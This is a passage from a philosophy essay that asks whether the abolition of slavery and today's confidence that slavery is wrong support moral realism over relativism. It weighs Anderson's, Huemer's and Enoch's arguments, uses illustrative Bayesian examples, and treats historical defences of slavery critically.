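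People also learned from what Anderson, following John Dewey, calls experiments in living. After slavery ended, people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to find out how free labour would work. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that freed people disputed the terms of their work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. Their conduct also partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

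This account is strongest where defenders of slavery relied on factual claims. Calhoun and Fitzhugh said slaves were contented, and the escapes are excellent evidence that they were not. The account is weaker as a neutral test of moral progress, because Anderson starts from the view that moral principles are those everyone could agree to live by. On that view, enslaved people's refusal to accept slavery counts directly against it. A slaveholder who thought their agreement didn't matter would reject that starting point, and Anderson would need a moral argument to answer him.

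### What would tell the explanations apart

A third kind of explanation appeals to economic, political or cultural causes rather than to moral truth or better moral thinking. On the economic version, people turned against slavery when wage labour gave them another way to get the work done. On the political version, abolition depended on wars, religious movements and national rivalries. Lincoln, for example, issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to help win a war. The book *Moral Teleology* attributes modern moral progress to cultural evolution and argues that realists cannot account for it.

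| | Huemer: growing moral knowledge | Anderson: correction of bias | Economic and political causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When opinion changes | Gradually, as each generation corrects some errors | When people who suffer under a practice can make others listen | When people can do without the practice, or gain by ending it |
| Who changes first | The most reflective and least biased | Those who suffer, then people they can reach | Those with least to lose |
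| Societies with no contact | Tend to reach the same view separately | Reach it if similar protests succeed | Reach it if their circumstances are similar |
| If slavery became profitable again | Most people would still condemn it | They would condemn it as long as its victims had a voice | Many would begin to excuse it |

Comparing separate societies would be the most useful test, but history provides little basis for it. In an 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown argues that only one antislavery movement has succeeded and lasted, and that it arose from an unusual set of political, social and religious circumstances. Every country has now banned slavery, but if Brown is right, these bans do not reflect dozens of separate discoveries that it is wrong. Modern astronomy also spread from a few places, so borrowing alone doesn't discredit a belief, but we need to know why people accepted it when it reached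 them. As *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues, people can converge for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence, so a realist has to show that they converged for the right reasons.

The timing is also a problem for Huemer's theory. Aristotle had heard the argument that slavery is unjust because it rests on force, but most people did not accept it for more than two thousand years. Huemer can say that moral knowledge grows slowly, but then his theory would have fitted almost any date. A simple economic account also has trouble, because slavery was not dying out in the United States when northern opposition grew. According to an introduction to Calhoun's speech, the number of slaves there rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to over two million in 1830. The economic account works better if it is limited to the North, where people could condemn slavery without giving up their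 livelihoods.

Enslaved people were the first to object to slavery, as Anderson would predict. Huemer expects reformers to be disproportionately authors, professors and political leaders, a description that fits Condorcet better than the slaves who ran away. But slaves had an obvious interest in ending slavery, so self-interest could also explain their opposition.

These explanations can also be combined. A realist can accept Anderson's history and say that contention forced people to notice a moral fact. Blackburn could say that contention gave them the information and imagination that he thinks improve an attitude. An error theorist could say that it removed false beliefs about how slaves lived. The history by itself therefore gives realism little support, but it refutes only those realists who need moral truth to explain it. It does not refute Enoch, for example, because his case for realism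 depends on what people need in order to deliberate.

### Whether a relativist can call abolition progress

Abolition was obviously progress by the framework most people now accept. But judging by that framework makes any change that brings people closer to our opinions count as progress. A planter could have used his own framework in the same way to call the spread of slavery progress.

A relativist can criticise slavery by appealing to the slaveholders' deeper commitments, as Harman did with the first of his imaginary slave societies. Calhoun claimed that slavery was good for both races, and Aristotle claimed that natural slavery was in the slave's interest as well as the master's. Both defences fail once we learn that enslaved people were desperate to escape, so abolition was an improvement by standards that these men professed. It may not have been an improvement by the standards of a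 slaveholder who openly didn't care what happened to his slaves. Making one's views more consistent can also make them worse. Fitzhugh saw that his arguments for slavery applied to poor white workers, and concluded that they should have masters too.

Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, complains that discussions of relativism often treat communities as complete and harmonious, which makes it hard to see how their norms could change. In South Carolina, owners, slaves and some white dissenters did not share one settled framework. Sodoma builds on Velleman's argument that some kinds of relativism provide their own standard of progress, which is roughly how well people can make sense of themselves and one another. Slave societies might do badly by this standard, since owners had to misunderstand the people they owned. But if the standard applies to every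 framework, then at least one important standard is not relative, and if it doesn't, a slaveholder can ignore it.

A relativist can also deny that abolition was progress. In *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, Catherine Wilson describes anti-realists who think our views differ from the slaveholders' much as our clothes differ from our great-great-grandmothers'. This position is consistent, but it implies that people who turned against slavery learned nothing about right and wrong in doing so.

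### Whether "slavery was always wrong" is true or false

Wilson also sets out an argument that the sentence "slavery was always wrong" is neither true nor false. Someone who says that slave labour in today's diamond mines is wrong can rouse people to oppose it, but nobody can now rouse opposition to slavery in ancient Athens. So the sentence about the past has no possible use, which means it has no meaning and therefore no truth value.

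Wilson replies that we can include the ancients among "us". We say that we have sent a man to the moon, though people in the London borough of Redbridge had no particular part in it. In the same way, humanity has learned that slavery is wrong. If ancient slavery was not wrong, or was neither wrong nor not wrong, we have learned nothing about it since, which Wilson finds plainly false. An error theorist would answer that opinions changed and some factual mistakes disappeared, but that there was no moral truth to learn.

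A more direct reply is that people use the sentence all the time, for example when they argue about compensation or about whether to honour a slaveholder with a statue. A sentence can also be true even if nobody has a use for it. It is either true or false that Aristotle had an even number of hairs on his head on the day he died. Williams's distinction between real and notional confrontations supports only the claim that there is little point in saying the Aztecs were wrong to kill their captives, not the stronger claim, which Wilson attributes to him, that saying so is meaningless.

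Another objection on Wilson's list is harder to answer. Some reflective philosophers of the past had the same basic emotions as we do and thought slavery acceptable, so how can we be sure that we know better? If Aristotle's view of slavery and ours contradict each other, as realists believe, then at least one side is confident and mistaken. Error theorists think both are. We can conclude that at least one side is mistaken without assuming that our own confidence is justified. So unless relativism is true, moral confidence can mislead even careful people.

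Planters' certainty that slavery was acceptable doesn't show that our certainty that it is wrong is unreliable. Doctors were once sure that an imbalance of four bodily fluids caused disease, and nobody treats their mistake as a reason to doubt that bacteria exist. A sceptic has to show that our conviction about slavery formed in a similar way to the planters'. In one respect it did, since most of us picked it up from the people around us and have never had to defend it against a capable opponent. But our conviction has also survived a long public dispute in which enslaved people took part, and, unlike the planters', it doesn't require believing that enslaved people were happy even though they kept running away.

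## Whether moral confidence is evidence against relativism

Relativists can be as sure as anyone that slavery is wrong, so their critics have to explain why this certainty counts against relativism. A critic might be relying on any of three things:

- the judgement that slavery is wrong
- the independence claim, that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it
- the psychological fact that nearly everyone today is confident that slavery is wrong

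The judgement that slavery is wrong is easy to confuse with the psychological fact that people are confident it is wrong. An anthropologist with no opinion about slavery could record that confidence, just as she could record that the ancient Greeks believed in Zeus. But only someone who thinks slavery is wrong can use the judgement as a premise.

### The judgement that slavery is wrong

If we put relativism in the place of error theory, the Moorean argument becomes:

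1. If relativism is true, slavery is not wrong.
2. Slavery is wrong.
3. So relativism is false.

In McPherson's general form of such arguments, the theory under attack has to conflict with the common-sense premise. Error theory does, but speaker relativism doesn't. Speaker relativists hold that people who call slavery wrong speak truly if their own framework condemns it, and ours does. Assessor relativists can also say that slavery is wrong, because it is wrong by the standards we use to assess it. Both kinds of relativist can accept the second premise and reject the first.

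A speaker relativist admits that a planter can speak truly when he says that slavery is not wrong. The first premise may still look right for that reason, but, as Harman pointed out, it doesn't follow that slavery is not wrong. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, describes two people facing each other across a dinner table. The salt is to the right of the pepper for one and to the left for the other, and each can agree that the other speaks truly.

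Some speaker relativists are more vulnerable to the Moorean argument than this suggests. On the version that Tilley discusses, a moral statement is true if it agrees with the norms of the speaker's culture. We then speak truly when we condemn slavery, but Samuel Sewall probably spoke falsely when he condemned it in 1700, since most people around him took it for granted. The argument's first premise would have been true for Sewall, so he could have used the argument. It would be strange if a few dissenters could use it but lost it once everyone agreed with them. We can show the problem with a different premise, that Sewall was right. A speaker relativist can avoid it by appealing to the speaker's own standards instead of the culture's.

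The argument does better against agent relativism, on which slavery was wrong in a society only if that society's framework condemned it. Here the critic needs a premise about the past:

1. If agent relativism is true, slavery was not wrong in any society whose framework permitted it.
2. Slavery was wrong in every society that practised it.
3. So if the framework of any such society permitted slavery, agent relativism is false.

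An agent relativist could reply that no society's framework ever permitted slavery, because its deeper principles always condemned it. He would have to defend this sweeping historical claim society by society. Kagan's chapter *Relativism* describes another reply, that a society might be bound by the code that would have the best results there, or the one its members would agree on after suitable bargaining, rather than the one they accept. If the right code for every society forbids slavery, this relativist can condemn it everywhere, but he has given up most of what makes relativism controversial.

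Agent relativism has some very implausible implications if it relies on the codes people actually accept. It implies, as Kagan points out, that a reformer in a society whose code permits slavery speaks falsely when she calls slavery wrong, although her claim may become true if she persuades enough people. Tilley imagines a culture that burns each family's first-born child at age two because people believe that nothing else will keep plagues away. A woman there studies disease and discovers that the burnings make no difference to plagues. According to agent relativism, her discovery has no bearing on whether the burnings are wrong, since the norms still require them. Most people would reject that conclusion about as confidently as they judge slavery to be wrong.

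### The claim that slavery would be wrong whatever people thought

Critics who want an argument against all relativists usually turn to independence:

1. If relativism is true, slavery would not be wrong if everyone approved of it.
2. Slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.
3. So relativism is false.

The second premise goes beyond the judgement that slavery is wrong. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 that slavery is wrong and, supposing that it is, a credence of 0.8 that it would still be wrong if everyone approved. Their credence that both are true should be about 0.79. The 0.8 is invented, but it is higher than most people's credence if the surveys are any guide, since at most about a third of one American sample chose a theory of morality compatible with slavery being wrong whether or not anyone approves.

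Surveys measure how confident people are in a claim, but the critic needs to show how much confidence the claim deserves. Many respondents had probably never considered the moral case for thinking that slavery's wrongness doesn't depend on people's attitudes, which is that slavery would still put people in an owner's power even if everyone approved of it.

A relativist who judges the imagined world by our actual framework can accept this reasoning, in which case he accepts the second premise and rejects the first. A realist will object that he meant something stronger, that slavery would be wrong *whatever* framework anyone used to judge it. Relativists must deny this stronger claim, but thinking about what slavery does to people doesn't establish it, because we rely on our own standards when we decide that being in an owner's power matters. Independence is therefore most credible on the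 reading that relativists can accept.

The stronger reading has some support in how people think. Enoch says that if everyone in a society accepted discrimination against women, they would be missing something important. This seems a natural way to describe them. A relativist can say that they fall short of our standards, but can't easily say that they have failed to notice something.

Other relativists concede that people believe the stronger claim and try to explain the belief away. They may say, as Mackie did, that people project their attitudes onto the world, or that people misunderstand their own words. Kagan mentions that very young children sometimes think of things as simply on the left, without realising that left and right depend on a frame of reference.

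It is easier to mistake something relative for something absolute when everyone shares the same point of view. Dasgupta gives the example of a theory on which to be red is to look red to typical human beings. If the theory is correct, the colour of a tomato depends on us, but we rarely notice because people see colours so similarly. Nearly everyone now accepts a moral framework that condemns slavery, so a relativist should expect slavery's wrongness to seem absolute.

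That explanation is reasonable for how things seem today, but it doesn't fit 1850. Two people at a dinner table soon realise that they mean different things by "on the right" and stop arguing. Planters and abolitionists kept arguing, so if "wrong" works the same way, people are very slow to notice it. Tilley also asks us to imagine that Yoko says abortion is right, and Celia replies that what Yoko says is perfectly true but abortion is not right. This sounds like a contradiction, whereas the same remark about the salt and the pepper makes sense once we see where the speakers are sitting.

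This would not be a problem for Harman, because he allows that many people mean something absolute by "wrong" and proposes changing how the word is used. It is also not a problem for assessor relativists, who agree that Celia contradicts herself. But a relativist who says that ordinary people have misunderstood their own words needs evidence other than the way those people argue.

The critic's argument can also succeed if independence is less credible than the judgement that slavery is wrong, as long as it is more credible than the case for relativism. That case usually starts from the differences between moral codes, which Kagan thinks we can explain without relativism. Codes differ because different religions came to dominate, different teachers became famous, and different outlooks suited the people in power. If relativism has no better support, even the stronger reading of independence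 may be credible enough to count against it. The argument would still be much weaker than the one against error theory, because fewer people accept its premise and relativists can explain fairly well why that premise seems true.

### The fact that people are confident

Someone might drop both premises and appeal only to the psychological fact that nearly everyone is sure slavery is wrong. Perhaps this would be surprising unless there were an objective moral truth for people to recognise.

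Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Wet pavements are evidence that it rained, but they don't help us decide whether it rained in the morning or the afternoon if either would have left them equally wet. To apply this to moral confidence, suppose that realism and relativism are the only possibilities and that each starts with a probability of 50%. This figure and the others below are invented.

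| | Equal likelihoods | Unequal likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of realism at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that people would be this confident if realism is true | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability that people would be this confident if relativism is true | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of realism afterwards | 50% | About 62% |

In the first case, both theories predict the confidence very well, so observing it doesn't change their probabilities. In the second, we multiply each theory's starting probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.40 for realism and 0.25 for relativism. Realism's share of the total is 0.40 divided by 0.65, or about 62%.

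The confidence of billions of people would be much stronger evidence than this if each had reached the conviction separately. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the one in the second case, would raise the probability of realism from 50% to about 99%. But people learn moral opinions from one another. If the historian Christopher Brown is right that only one antislavery movement succeeded and lasted, much of the world's present confidence may have a single source, and so shouldn't be counted as many separate pieces of evidence.

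I think the truth is closer to the case of equal likelihoods. Parents and schools teach children that slavery is wrong, the law forbids it, and anyone who defends it in public can expect to lose friends and perhaps a job. These pressures would make people confident whether or not morality is objective. Kagan compares a society's moral code, as relativists understand it, to the grammar of its language. Native speakers can be completely sure that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though the rules of grammar depend on how they and their neighbours speak.

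Robust realists can't easily argue that moral confidence is more likely if their view is true than if relativism is. They hold that wrongness has no effects, so it doesn't help cause anyone's conviction. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, argue that the explanation of why we find a moral judgement plausible is then the same whether or not the judgement is true, so its plausibility can't indicate that it is true. A relativist can accept the robust realist's whole account of how people became confident and leave out the moral fact.

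A realist like Huemer, who thinks that people grasp moral truths by reason, has a better case for using the unequal likelihoods. If people can recognise moral truth, we should expect them to end up confident of it. But he also has to count as evidence the centuries in which most free people accepted slavery. If this long acceptance had a probability of 0.3 under realism and 0.6 under relativism, adding it to the second case lowers the probability of realism from 62% to about 44%. Huemer would dispute these figures, because he thinks that bias and upbringing explain why people were so slow to see the truth. If he is right and the two probabilities are equal, the probability of realism stays at 62%.

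Widespread confidence in *independence* would be better evidence for realism, since relativists have more trouble explaining it. But the surveys have not found it.

### Confidence on both sides

People have been confident that slavery was acceptable, which affects how strongly our own confidence counts as evidence. Sayre-McCord (2013) writes in *Epistemology, Moral* that confidence alone, especially when others are equally confident of the opposite, "is not really evidence that we know what we think we do".

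A person's confidence is usually some sign that he has good grounds. McPherson cites Richard Foley's point that anyone living a remotely normal life has to trust his own ability to form beliefs. But it would be conceited to trust one's own ability and not other people's without some reason to think them less reliable. Suppose that people this confident about a moral question are right four times out of five. If all we know is that one such person condemns slavery, we should be 80% sure that it is wrong. If we then learn that another equally reliable person is just as confident that slavery is permissible, we should fall back to 50%.

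Calhoun's confidence that slavery was good depended partly on false beliefs about how enslaved people felt, and he stood to gain from being right. These are reasons to trust our judgement more than his, and our feeling of certainty adds little to them. If a planter and an abolitionist could each cite only how sure they were, an outsider would have no reason to side with either.

Even if the two kinds of confidence cancelled out, that would not support relativism. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a car was red, we don't conclude that it was red for one and blue for the other. Enoch examines several arguments from moral disagreement against realism and concludes that disagreement in itself has almost no weight. Sayre-McCord agrees that people can know something that others dispute, as they do with evolution and vaccines. He thinks the more serious worry is that some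 moral disputes might survive all possible evidence and argument, in which case many people would say that neither side knows it is right. The dispute over slavery may have been like this when a slaveholder knew what he was doing to people and didn't care.

We can still rely on the conviction that slavery is wrong. As Sayre-McCord points out, nearly everyone who believes in moral knowledge starts by taking some moral convictions at face value, and without them nothing would count as evidence for any moral view. Physicists likewise have to rely on observations of the physical world to defend theories about it. So we can use the wrongness of slavery as evidence about other moral questions, such as whether forced prison labour is wrong. That conviction is less useful for choosing between realism and relativism, because a relativist starts from it too.

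### Enoch's argument from conflict

Enoch's argument starts from a different conviction, about how people should behave when they disagree. He first gave it in *How Objectivity Matters* and developed it in his book *Taking Morality Seriously*. In Marshall's interview *shameless realism goes robust*, Enoch introduces it with the example of two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla. Neither should insist on his favourite, and perhaps they should settle for strawberry.

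Factual disputes are different. If two people have to defuse a bomb, and one of them rightly thinks they should cut the red wire while the other wrongly favours the blue, the first should not agree to toss a coin. Enoch thinks moral disputes are like this. A university handout, *Robust realism* (2026), sets out his argument in steps. Applied to two founders of a settlement who must decide whether to allow slavery, it runs as follows:

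1. Suppose that moral judgements only report preferences, like a preference for tennis over the cinema.
2. Then the founders' conflict over slavery is only a conflict of preferences.
3. When a conflict is only one of preferences, both sides should accept an impartial compromise, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
4. So the founder who opposes slavery should agree to a compromise, such as tossing a coin.
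5. But he should not agree to this.
6. So moral judgements do not only report preferences.

The fifth step is a moral judgement, and most people are about as sure of it as they are that slavery is wrong. The argument therefore lets moral conviction count against relativism, which the Moorean argument could not challenge.

Enoch doesn't think anyone holds the view in the first step, but he thinks a similar problem faces more sophisticated theories, on which moral truth depends on our attitudes in some other way. Their defenders can say that moral attitudes are special and don't call for compromise, but they need to explain why. A realist can explain why, because he thinks one of the founders is right about a fact.

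Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, reply that whether people should compromise depends on how important it is to get their way, not on whether the dispute is moral. In one pair of cases, two friends who want to spend the afternoon together should compromise if one prefers a film and the other tennis. In the other case, the friends want to volunteer together and disagree only about whether it is morally better to help a film society or to give tennis lessons to troubled teenagers. This disagreement is moral, but refusing to compromise seems just as unreasonable.

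In another case, one friend wants to torture a dog and the other would rather play tennis. The first agrees that torturing the dog is wrong and wants to do it for that reason. They differ only in their preferences, not in their moral views, but the second friend should certainly not compromise. Jefferson, who owned slaves while condemning slavery, is a real example. An abolitionist settling the matter with him would have had no more reason to toss a coin than if Jefferson had thought slavery permissible.

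Manne and Sobel also doubt that preferences generally call for compromise. If you have two watches and I have none, my wanting both doesn't mean that you owe me one. If I want more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us needs to become indifferent. Compromise seems called for mainly when both people want to act together, as the friends do. Enoch accepts that his principle has exceptions, but the more it has, the more easily a relativist can say that slavery is one of them.

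He might still object that relativists aren't entitled to the idea of importance. The founder who opposes slavery thinks it's important to keep slavery out, and the other may think it's just as important to let it in. Manne and Sobel leave open whether every theory of this kind can make sense of something being important in itself, and not just to somebody. A relativist will say that keeping slavery out is important by our framework, which brings back the original dispute about whether that is enough.

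In *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book, Sepielli gives a reply that fits slavery even better. When two people find a stray dog and one wants to torture it, the dog is also a party to the conflict. An impartial solution has to consider its interests, which are far stronger than the torturer's. The same reasoning applies to the two founders. Tossing a coin would be impartial between them but would ignore the people they might enslave, so the founder who refuses to compromise is the one being impartial. Enoch objects to a similar suggestion because it still gives the torturer's wishes some weight, when they should have none. Sepielli answers that being impartial between people doesn't require us to count all their preferences, and that we can disregard the offensive ones.

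Björnsson and Francén Olinder offer an explanation that speaker relativists can adopt. They suggest that moral attitudes serve to help people cooperate, partly by settling conflicts between what they want. Someone who thinks an action is right already thinks it takes proper account of everyone's interests. If he treated his moral judgement as one more preference to trade against the others, it could no longer serve that function. On this account, calling slavery wrong might mean saying that it violates basic standards for living together that the speaker endorses. Those standards would call for compromise over ice cream but forbid it over slavery.

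According to the handout, a determined opponent of realism could reject the fifth step and revise his moral views to fit his theory. A relativist who did this would have to say that the founder should toss the coin after all. The replies about importance and the people who would be enslaved are much better, because they let him keep the conviction.

Slavery is a poor test case for Enoch because the suffering of its victims gives everyone an excellent reason not to compromise, whichever theory of morality is correct. A moral dispute in which little is at stake and no third party suffers would support his argument better, if people still felt entitled to refuse to compromise. The example of the two volunteers is close to this, and there that conviction seems to disappear.

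The argument is stronger against some kinds of relativism than others. It works against relativists who think a moral framework is only a set of preferences, like tastes in ice cream. Speaker relativists who see frameworks as standards for living together can give the replies above. Assessor relativists can give them too, and can add that the founder who favours slavery is saying something false, as his opponent assesses it.

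Enoch's argument about preferences doesn't apply to agent relativists, because they think whether it was wrong of the planters to own slaves is a factual question about the planters' framework. If that framework permitted slavery, an abolitionist who said that the planters were doing wrong was mistaken, like the man who wants to cut the blue wire. But the abolitionist's own conduct falls under his own framework, which may have required him to fight slavery wherever he found it. An agent relativist may therefore have to say that the abolitionist was right to fight the planters even though they were doing nothing wrong.
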